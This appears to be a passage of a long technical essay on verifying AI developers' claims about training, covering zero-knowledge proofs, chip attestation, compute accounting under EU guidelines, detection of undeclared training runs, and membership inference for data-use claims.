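The verifier holds commitments to w, the dataset and w′. The developer proves that it knows numbers that match those commitments and satisfy all four equations, without revealing them to the verifier. The proof for the next step starts from the commitment to w′, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the released ones.

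In a large model, one step involves an enormous number of such equations, mostly from multiplying matrices. Proof systems use random tests to avoid checking them one by one. Suppose the developer says that C is the product of matrices A and B. The verifier can pick a random vector r and check whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong in even one entry, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For n × n matrices, this test takes on the order of n² operations, whereas recomputing the product takes n³. Most provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol, a more powerful technique based on the same idea. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ᵏ terms to k short rounds of random questions and answers.

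### Why rounding and size make proofs expensive

These tests need exact arithmetic. Provers work in a finite field, a system of whole numbers that wraps around at a large prime, where the order of additions never affects the result. GPUs round after each operation, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is exactly what the GPU computed. The test would then reject an honest developer.

Provers usually get around this by converting the model's numbers to scaled integers and proving the step on those. The proof then describes a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that this mismatch is acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving its training, where the claim is that particular operations took place. The replay experiments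 also showed that small numerical differences grow over a long run, so a developer that trained in floating point couldn't expect an integer version of the run to end with the weights it released.

The other obstacle is the amount of memory a proof needs. The developer has to account for every intermediate value in the step, and many proof systems store each one as a 256-bit number where the GPU used 16 bits. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the total memory for proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model at about 2.9 terabytes. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

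Proving a run takes even longer if the proof must reproduce the GPU's own rounding. For Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that an exact check of every matrix product in one training step would take 5.5×10¹⁸ constraints (the elementary equations that a prover handles). If 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints a second, as they assume, proving that one step would take about 170 years.

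### The record so far

Liang and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues (2023) with the first practical proofs of training, which covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkDL* (2023) extended proofs to deep networks. The Kaizen system (2024) proves full updates of an image classifier, and VeriLoRA (2026) proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

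| Work | What the developer proves | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
| *zkDL* | One update of an eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | One update of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion, nearly all frozen | 122–249 s |
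| Liang and colleagues | The score of a finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 s |

The table shows what people have managed to prove, but it is a poor guide to which system is fastest because the times come from different networks, hardware and proof systems. Where privacy doesn't matter, replay is far faster. Srivastava and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per iteration for Kaizen's task, compared with 15 minutes for Kaizen.

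VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* later measured a ratio of 5,000 to 11,100 on a 7-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text. At 249 seconds of proving per step, a modest fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take 69 hours to prove. VFT, another system for proving fine-tuning, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate for the whole run.

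Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has proved backpropagation (the backward pass that computes the gradients) for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Kaizen and *zkDL* exceeded a million weights, but with other kinds of network and in finite-field arithmetic. VeriLoRA dealt with language models, also in a finite field, but updated only the small added part. These results are consistent with that statement, but most of the table seems to contradict a broader one elsewhere in the paper, that nobody has ever proved backpropagation for a model with even a million weights.

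Liang and colleagues' October 2026 system, zkLLMPoT, avoids the backward pass. The developer proves only a committed checkpoint's score on the auditor's texts, which takes one forward pass however long the training was. The times in the table are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, and nobody has yet timed a complete proof for a real model. Although the name stands for "proof of training", the certificate does not verify the steps that led to the checkpoint, so a developer that had copied a competitor's weights could obtain the same one.

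### A design for frontier-scale runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to keep the GPU's floating-point arithmetic and give up proving every step. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash,

h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(θ₀) )

where the roots are those of Merkle trees. The specification describes one complete training step in machine-readable form, down to the order in which the chips add numbers. The auditor sees only its hash, so the model's architecture stays private. The auditor then picks documents at random from the committed dataset, and the developer trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Because the developer couldn't know which documents the auditor would pick, this test ties the published hash to code that really runs on the cluster.

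During training, the developer hashes six arrays of intermediate values in every layer at every step and adds the hashes to a public chain. A dishonest developer could still invent a consistent set of values for a run that never took place. The design therefore adds network taps, which are devices that sit on the cables between servers and hash the passing traffic. The auditor owns the taps in the stronger version, while in the weaker one the developer's network cards hash the traffic and sign the results.

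The auditor also commits to a secret random seed before the run and reveals it only after the chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove. A small example in the paper shows how a challenge works. Two servers each hold one layer of a model, and the first sends its output to the second. The auditor's seed selects one number in that output. The developer loads the stored weights, recomputes the step on its GPUs, and passes the relevant values to a proof program, which checks that

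- the input row, the weight column and the output number all match the published roots;
- multiplying and adding the inputs and weights, with the GPU's exact rounding, gives that output number;
- the result, after the layer's activation function, appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

The auditor learns only that the checks passed. To reproduce the rounding, the proof program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and fraction and applies the rounding rules to these as whole numbers. This takes about 90 constraints for every multiplication and addition, which is practical only because, for most matrix products, the program checks a sample of 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the probability that the sample misses all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. By the paper's estimates, sampling cuts the time to prove a full Llama 3.1 step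 from 170 years to about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, at a cost of $14,000.

Finally, the developer can commit to limits in advance. For a limit on compute, each step proof carries a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

where f(t) is the compute that the specification implies for step t. The developer can't produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over the limit. The same mechanism could enforce a ban on a reinforcement learning phase, or a ceiling on the share of documents that a public classifier flags. How well the design catches developers who under-declare their compute is a matter for the next section.

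### What the design would cost and what it would miss

The estimated overhead for the developer is about 2 to 10%, based on a training run that costs $100 million.

| Cost | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give identical results every time | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
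| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Answering challenges | About 0.3% | Estimate |

Only the top row contains a measurement, taken on a single server with a model about one-sixtieth the size of the target. Larger runs also split matrix multiplications between chips, and the existing ways of making the results reproducible cut communication speed by 64% or more. The proposed solution is custom software, which nobody has written yet.

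*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported an overhead of around 5×10⁵ for existing proof methods, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The two figures differ so much mainly because existing methods put the whole computation through the prover, while in the new design the GPUs do the computation and the developer proves a small sample of it afterwards.

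Sampling has the same weakness here as in replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that their scheme detects bulk cheating but not a single targeted step. The challenges are also cheap only if they are small. The $326,000 budget behind the 0.3% figure covers 10,600 checks of single operations or a few layers, but only ten full steps. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, which would more than double even the upper estimate of the overhead.

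Storage is also a constraint, because each copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes and keeping one from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. If the developer doesn't keep every copy, the auditor has to issue challenges before the developer deletes the relevant ones, or the developer has to recreate them exactly from older checkpoints. A run of this size would also suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning, and nobody can tell an individual error from deliberate tampering.

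The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Several of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible within about three years, but they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is the lack of a floating-point proof of backpropagation, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof is impossible.

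### Attestation by secure chips

A chip that supports attestation contains a private signing key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that it loads only approved system software. That software can then sign a statement such as "this code, run on inputs with this hash, produced weights with this hash". The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and relies on the manufacturer's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Baker and colleagues describe how such signed statements could record a model's whole history, and how secure boot might stop a developer from leaving any out.

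The advantage of secure hardware over zero-knowledge proofs is speed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites secure-hardware systems that took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation, while full zero-knowledge proofs were slower by several orders of magnitude. Those figures are for running small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about training. For fine-tuning, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a system that commits to intermediate values during the run and later repeats a sample of the work inside secure hardware. This system slowed training by 11 to 36%.

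The verifier has to trust that nobody has extracted a key or bypassed secure boot, but hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's security module in 2020 despite its high certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for anchoring trust in hardware. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had secure boot failures.

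Trusted hardware is especially hard to use for verifying a developer's claims, because the developer owns the chips and can open and probe them for as long as it likes. With one extracted key, it could sign a flawless record of a training run that never happened, and the verifier would have no statistical trace to look for. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident cameras and random inspections, which would help. But manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing the roughly 4 million data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion.

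The security of a cryptographic proof rests on a mathematical assumption, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, which is equally difficult for everyone, including the developer and its government. A chip's security depends on its designer, its factory and everyone who has handled it since. Chinese and American verifiers, for example, have little reason to trust keys installed by each other's companies. A cryptographer can also calculate a proof's soundness error, whereas nobody can quantify the chance that a key has leaked.

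The contrast is less sharp in practice, because proof software can also have bugs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* examined a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's answers, and found that its proofs still passed after someone altered the weights, because the code had never tied the weights to the claim. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also depends partly on hardware, because its taps have to report the traffic accurately. They leave open what happens if the developer compromises a tap.

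Even so, a verifier can inspect proof software and fix its faults without replacing any chips. I therefore consider a sound proof stronger than an attestation, and an attestation from chips under independent physical guard much stronger than one from chips that only the developer holds.

### Keeping data and weights secret during a check

Secure chips can protect both parties' secrets through confidential computing. The developer supplies encrypted weights and data, the verifier supplies an encrypted test, and the chip gives access only to a program whose code both have read. The chip then signs the result. The developer can't prepare for the test questions because it doesn't see them, and the verifier doesn't see the weights. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but they expect that attackers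 could break the current versions.

Two parties who distrust every available chip could use what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier provides the computers and guards them against tampering. The developer controls the building and everything that leaves it, including cables, storage devices and radio signals. The developer can bring in its weights and data for replay or testing, and only a short verdict comes out. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a model with 405 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 6.5 trillion bits. Even a thousand answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights, though a well-chosen question could still expose a valuable fact about the training method.

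Zero-knowledge proofs don't require a shared building, but they still reveal some information about the run. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the auditor learns how many steps the run took and can work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model. The taps must also hash the traffic with a secret key so that the auditor can't confirm guesses about its contents.

### Correct computation on false inputs

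All of these methods establish that a declared computation took place on declared inputs, but none can establish that the inputs were what the developer called them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a particular website. A trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that the report is accurate. Laminator, a system that produces hardware attestations about models, has the same limit with training data. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Laminator can support conclusions about where a dataset came from only when combined with signed certificates from trusted outsiders.

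In the invented model card, the developer says that it trained Larch-1 on the Halden News Archive under licence. The developer could prove that every training step used documents from a committed folder named "Halden", and a secure chip could sign the same statement. To know that the folder contains the real archive, the verifier needs evidence from Halden, such as a signed hash of the collection and a copy of the licence. Without such evidence, the developer could fill the folder with text from anywhere, and the proof and signature would still be valid.

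## Compute claims, and whether any work was left off the record

Clause 1 of the invented model card says the developer used at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train Larch-1. To check this, a verifier first has to know which operations count, then find out whether the developer did any of the work on machines it didn't mention.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two standard estimates. One starts from the model:

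C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much again, which gives 6 in total. The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U its utilisation, the share of that peak speed it really achieves.

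Llama 3.1 405B can serve as an example for both. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

which is also the total that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from Meta's own report. The run used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Assume for illustration that they ran for 68 days (5.88×10⁶ seconds) at 40% utilisation:

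16,384 × 5.88×10⁶ × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the same chips would have done 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, more than clause 1 allows. An outsider can count chips and days but can't easily see utilisation, and Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P in the compute estimate should include only the weights that each token passes through. Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them per token, so using the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of about 31.

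The two estimates can also differ widely. One of the annex's anonymous examples is a language model with 1 billion weights that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission puts its compute at 6.5×10²³ FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. The other formula gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or much of their time went to work that the formula leaves out.

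The European Commission accepts any compute estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 4×10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have used 5.2×10²⁵ without breaking the guidelines. To support a claim that it used at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP, its estimate would have to be about 3.1×10²⁵ or lower.

### What counts as training

The EU needs to define training compute because its AI Act ties duties to compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) called this threshold outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* and reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*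 (2026) still gave that figure in July.

For the higher threshold, developers have to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
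| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one or started from | Training a parent model whose outputs this one learned to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training reward models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Recomputing intermediate values to save memory |

Clause 1 can be true or false depending on these rules. Suppose Larch-1 is the size of Llama 3.1 and took the same 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training. Beforehand, the developer used another model with 405 billion weights to write 10 trillion tokens of practice text and kept the best trillion. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, so this step took 8.1×10²⁴ FLOP. The EU total is then 4.6×10²⁵, and clause 1 is false. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 3.9×10²⁵. If it had published the text, the EU total would be 3.8×10²⁵. The released weights are the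 same in all three cases.

Distillation can make an even larger difference. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent model and 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train a smaller model to imitate it, then leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total. If the smaller model had started from the parent's weights instead, the parent's training would count toward that total.

The exception for recomputation affects anyone who measures compute with a meter. Chips often discard intermediate values to save memory and recompute them later, so Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations that a model's training requires from those that the hardware performs. If the chips repeat every prediction once, the hardware performs about 8 FLOP per weight per token, while the training requires 6. A perfect meter on the Llama run would then show 5.1×10²⁵ FLOP, but the EU total would still be 3.8×10²⁵.

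### "At least" and "at most"

A developer can prove that it used at least a certain amount of compute by opening a committed record. Each declared step takes a known amount of compute, so if a reliable replay of 300 random steps finds none that are false, the verifier can be 95% confident that the developer did at least 99% of the declared work. A customer who hires a computing firm wants to know this minimum, which holds regardless of what other work the firm did.

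A claim that training used at most a certain amount of compute can be false if the record omits even one machine. Even a record of every training step may understate how much work those steps took. It may also omit other work that counts toward the total, such as generating synthetic data. The running total in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design has the same gap, since it limits only the compute of the declared steps.

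### Three ways to under-declare a run

A developer that wants to appear to stay below a compute threshold can train a larger model, use more data or take more steps than it declares. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that detecting any of these would take few resources in their design.

A model larger than the declared one can be wider or deeper. A wider model has bigger weight matrices, so its weights sit at different positions in the Merkle tree that the developer committed to. The auditor can detect this with one request for a weight at a position that the declared design implies, because the developer can't produce a matching path. In a deeper model, the loss comes from a layer beyond the last declared one, so the values and gradients at the last declared layer don't fit the specification. The servers also exchange more data than a model of the declared depth would need. A developer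 who cheats more thoroughly might commit to a small model and secretly train a large one. The auditor would then have to detect the large model from the network traffic or a comparison with the released weights.

For extra data, suppose the developer trained on α times as much text as it committed to. Only 1/α of the text it used is then in the committed dataset. The auditor picks Q training inputs at random and asks the developer to show that each came from the dataset. Each request finds nothing wrong with probability 1/α, so

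P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

| Data used, compared with data declared (α) | Requests needed (Q) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 1 − 1/100 = 99% |
| 2 times | 7 | 1 − 1/128 = 99.2% |
| 1.1 times | 49 | 1 − 1/107 = 99.1% |

This is the sampling formula for replay again, with a false fraction f of 1 − 1/α. It works well here because a developer has to add a lot of data to change its compute total much. Detecting a 1% addition would take 463 requests, but an addition that small would barely change the total. The formula assumes that the auditor's requests can land on any input the developer used. If the developer leaves the extra steps out of the record, no request can reach them.

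Network taps are meant to detect training steps left off the record. Servers that share a training run have to exchange data at every step, and the taps count these exchanges. If an auditor finds enough exchanges for 120,000 steps but the record lists 100,000, then 20,000 are missing. The taps can't detect work done inside a single server or on a cluster without taps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit in these ways would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 full steps. Nobody has tested this on a real run, and they keep the larger sampling budget as their default in case a formal analysis finds ways to evade the cheaper checks.

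### Snapshots on every chip

All of these checks concern a cluster that the developer has declared. To rule out work elsewhere, the verifier needs coverage. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early proposal for achieving this with AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. In a large run, each snapshot holds only part of the model. Developers keep a training record for every model they train, and governments track the chips from the factory onwards. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. For each snapshot, the developer must supply a record that leads to those weights, and the inspector checks the record by replay. A snapshot without a matching record points to an undeclared run. A developer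 can thus use its training records to show that it did no forbidden training.

The number of chips an inspector must examine depends on how many a hidden run used. If a government tracks a million chips and a hidden run used 10,000 of them, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. If the run used only 100 chips, inspecting 300 gives about a 3% chance, and the inspector would need to examine about 30,000 to reach 95%. Inspection would also miss a job that starts and ends between two snapshots, because it leaves no trace on any chip.

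The design also needs chips whose software the developer can't alter. But Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might not be able to find. Because of these untracked chips, the system can reliably detect only runs above a certain size.

### Two places to hide work

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could leave work off the record. It could do undeclared work in a data centre that the verifier knows about, or use a data centre that the verifier does not know about. They describe six layers of checks, which they consider largely independent, and each would address both problems.

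| Layer | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a certificate for everything it runs | Chips refuse to run without approval |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't fit the declared work | Servers refuse to run without approval |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work doesn't explain the chips' running time or power use | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrap |
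| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the work | Staff, builders or suppliers report the site |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts | Staff give inconsistent accounts |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the work | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the site |

(In the right-hand column, the entries for network taps and sensors could be swapped, as neither depends on the other device in its row.)

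A developer needs only one gap, so it will choose the place where it is least likely to be caught. Metering known data centres and tracking chips are each of little use without the other, even when done well. A developer could also split the hidden work between known data centres and untracked chips, keeping each part below the detection threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each to prevent this.

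### Undeclared work in known data centres

The simplest form of compute accounting starts with chip-hours, which ordinary electricity meters on the servers can help to count. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

In the Llama example, 16,384 chips ran for 68 days, or 26.7 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes that a competent team could have reached 45% utilisation, the declared 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP would have needed only 23.7 million chip-hours. The other 3 million would be enough for 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP of secret work, but an honest team that reached only 40% would leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a team improve its efficiency, or look for further evidence in how the chips behaved.

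Power use is one source of evidence for a compute claim. If the verifier knows how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, it can estimate the total number of operations from power readings over time. That ratio changes with the number format, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature, so the same power reading may correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training or answering users. Meta also noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. The estimate also includes recomputed operations, which the verifier has to subtract.

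A more detailed method compares power use and data traffic over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. This would need good models of how each workload behaves, or trusted copies of the hardware to run it on. A developer might also find a way to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal pattern. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, so pattern-matching isn't yet a dependable check.

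Telling training from inference (running a finished model) is easier. Coarse measurements such as power draw may be enough, and Shavit points out that inference needs much less communication between chips. Baker and colleagues treat this only as a supplement, because it can't show what kind of training or inference took place. The distinction also fits compute claims poorly, because reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference and generating synthetic data is entirely inference. A verifier that ignored all inference would miss the 8.1×10²⁴ FLOP used to generate synthetic data in the example above.

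### Undeclared data centres

Meters can't help with an undeclared building, so the verifier has to track chips by checking the location and owner of a random sample from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to cover, though owners might agree to register many of them later. Chips that stop working without regular approval would make a hidden site useless. They would also let whoever grants approval shut down other people's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the consent of several parties.

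Satellite images may reveal large sites, but a government could build underground or disguise a data centre as something else. Hiding a site in these ways involves more people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so a verifier could start them soon. It is unknown how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such teams could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

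### Why small jobs escape

Coverage can support a claim that nobody did a hidden run above a given size, but it can't show that there was no hidden work at all. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computation on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would fall below that scale, but they would do about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 8% of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and enough to train a substantial model.

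Fine-tuning needs far less. By the European Commission's formula, training all 405 billion weights on another 10 million tokens takes

6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4×10¹⁹ FLOP

or less than a millionth of the original training. At 40% utilisation, this is about 17 chip-hours, so 64 H100s could finish in 16 minutes. Ten million tokens is the length of about a hundred novels, which is plenty of room for examples of a new behaviour. Shavit warns that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm and places it outside the scope of chip monitoring.

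Even very good meters would miss a job of this size. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, a 1% change in speed over one day is about 3,900 chip-hours, more than 200 times what the fine-tuning needs. The developer could also avoid the meters by renting a few servers elsewhere. EU law doesn't normally treat such a small change as creating a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

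The record still protects the released model to some extent. If the developer secretly fine-tunes the model and releases the result, anyone with the released weights and the record can see that the weights don't match the last entry. To hide the change, the developer would have to put false steps into the record, where replay might find them. Coverage matters most for copies that the developer keeps or gives to someone else, because no public record leads to them.

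### Grading clause 1

The claim "at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP" belongs in the second grade if it refers only to the declared training steps. The verifier then needs the committed record and must check that training didn't use a larger model, more data or more steps than declared.

Under the EU's definition, the clause drops to the third grade because the developer could have produced synthetic data on any machine, and the record can't show how many samples the developer threw away.

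The declared total also has to be far enough below the limit to allow for hidden work the verifier can't rule out. Suppose a verifier can rule out more than 3×10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in total. A developer that declares 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP can then support clause 1, because the true total is at most 3.9×10²⁵. A developer that declares 3.8×10²⁵ can't, even if it is telling the truth, because hidden work could bring the total to 4.1×10²⁵.

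## Data claims: what was used and what was left out

The invented model card states that Larch-1's training data included the Halden News Archive (clause 3) and excluded texts on enhancing pathogens (clause 4). A developer with a committed record can prove inclusion with fairly little effort. Proving exclusion is harder because the verifier has to rule out copies, paraphrases and false entries in the record, and someone has to decide what counts as a text on enhancing pathogens.

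### Inclusion from a record

To show that an article was used, the developer reveals the article and its Merkle path in the committed dataset, and the verifier replays a training step whose batch contains it. The Merkle path shows that the article was in the dataset, and the replay shows that the developer trained on it.

Training on a single article would make clause 3 true as written, so the verifier should ask what share of the archive the developer used. Suppose Halden publishes the root of a Merkle tree of its archive. The verifier draws 100 articles at random from Halden's list, and for each one the developer points to a training step that used it. If the verifier confirms all 100, it can be 95% confident that training used at least 97% of the archive, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%.

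Liu and Sharma's certificates also let a verifier search for a passage without knowing which document contains it. Each token is represented as a number, and the program reads every run of L consecutive tokens as the digits of one large number. In base 10 with L = 3, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give 314 and 141. The program then divides each of these numbers by a large prime and records the remainder. A verifier who has a passage of at least L tokens computes its remainders the same way and looks for them in the certificate. One extra space in a long passage no longer hides a copy, because the runs of tokens that don't contain the space still match.

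### Membership inference

A publisher that suspects a developer used its work without permission usually has no record of what the developer used, only the finished model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for classifiers and showed that it could work on models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

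For a language model, the simplest version of the test uses the loss, which training on a text tends to lower. The auditor compares the loss on the suspected article with the loss on similar articles known to be outside the training data. Suppose only 9 of 999 such articles have a loss as low as the suspected article's. An article outside the training data would rank that low by chance 1% of the time.

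The false-positive rate is the share of unused texts that the test wrongly flags. Researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The 1% in the example is correct only if the comparison articles resemble the suspected article in everything except whether the developer trained on them. Many studies have used comparison texts published after the model's training data ended. These mention later events, so the model would predict them worse even if it had not trained on the suspected article. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues, whose classifiers beat the published tests on several benchmarks without using the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues,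 2026) measured the effect by deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts. This changed the AUC by up to 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### Why outsiders usually can't bound the false positives

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better comparison texts don't solve the problem. The error rate that matters for a text x is

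FPR = Pr( the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x )

where the probability is over repeated training runs. To measure it, someone would have to train the model many times on its full dataset minus x. The publisher doesn't have the dataset and couldn't afford the training. It has one model, and doesn't know whether x was in the data.

The available substitutes are all flawed. An auditor can compare articles from just before and just after the training data ended, which differ less in topic and style. But this works only for material published around that date, and the developer may have collected the publisher's site a year earlier. An auditor can also use unpublished drafts of the same article, which the developer can't have trained on, but a model may have learned about the published version from other texts that discuss it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by supposing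 that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about the books.

The same weakness had come up earlier with other kinds of model. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag close neighbours of training examples, and noted that a developer could use this to discredit an auditor in court. Such neighbours are common in language data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that an unused text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches the original.

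A publisher can get around the problem by planting something random before publication. Suppose Halden adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article's web page. Later it computes the model's loss on all 10⁹ possible numbers, or on a large random sample of them, and finds where the real one ranks. If the developer never trained on the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to be near the top, so

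FPR ≤ k / 10⁹

for a test that flags the article when its number ranks in the first k. With k = 1,000, a false accusation has a chance of one in a million. The bound depends on the number being meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim recitation as evidence, along with watermarks, which are slight statistical preferences for certain words that a publisher builds into its text. When a model can reproduce pages of an unusual document from a short prompt, chance isn't a plausible explanation. These methods put some inclusion claims in the top grade, meaning they can be checked from the finished model. They don't help a publisher if it planted nothing in its text and the model can't recite that text.

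### Single documents and collections

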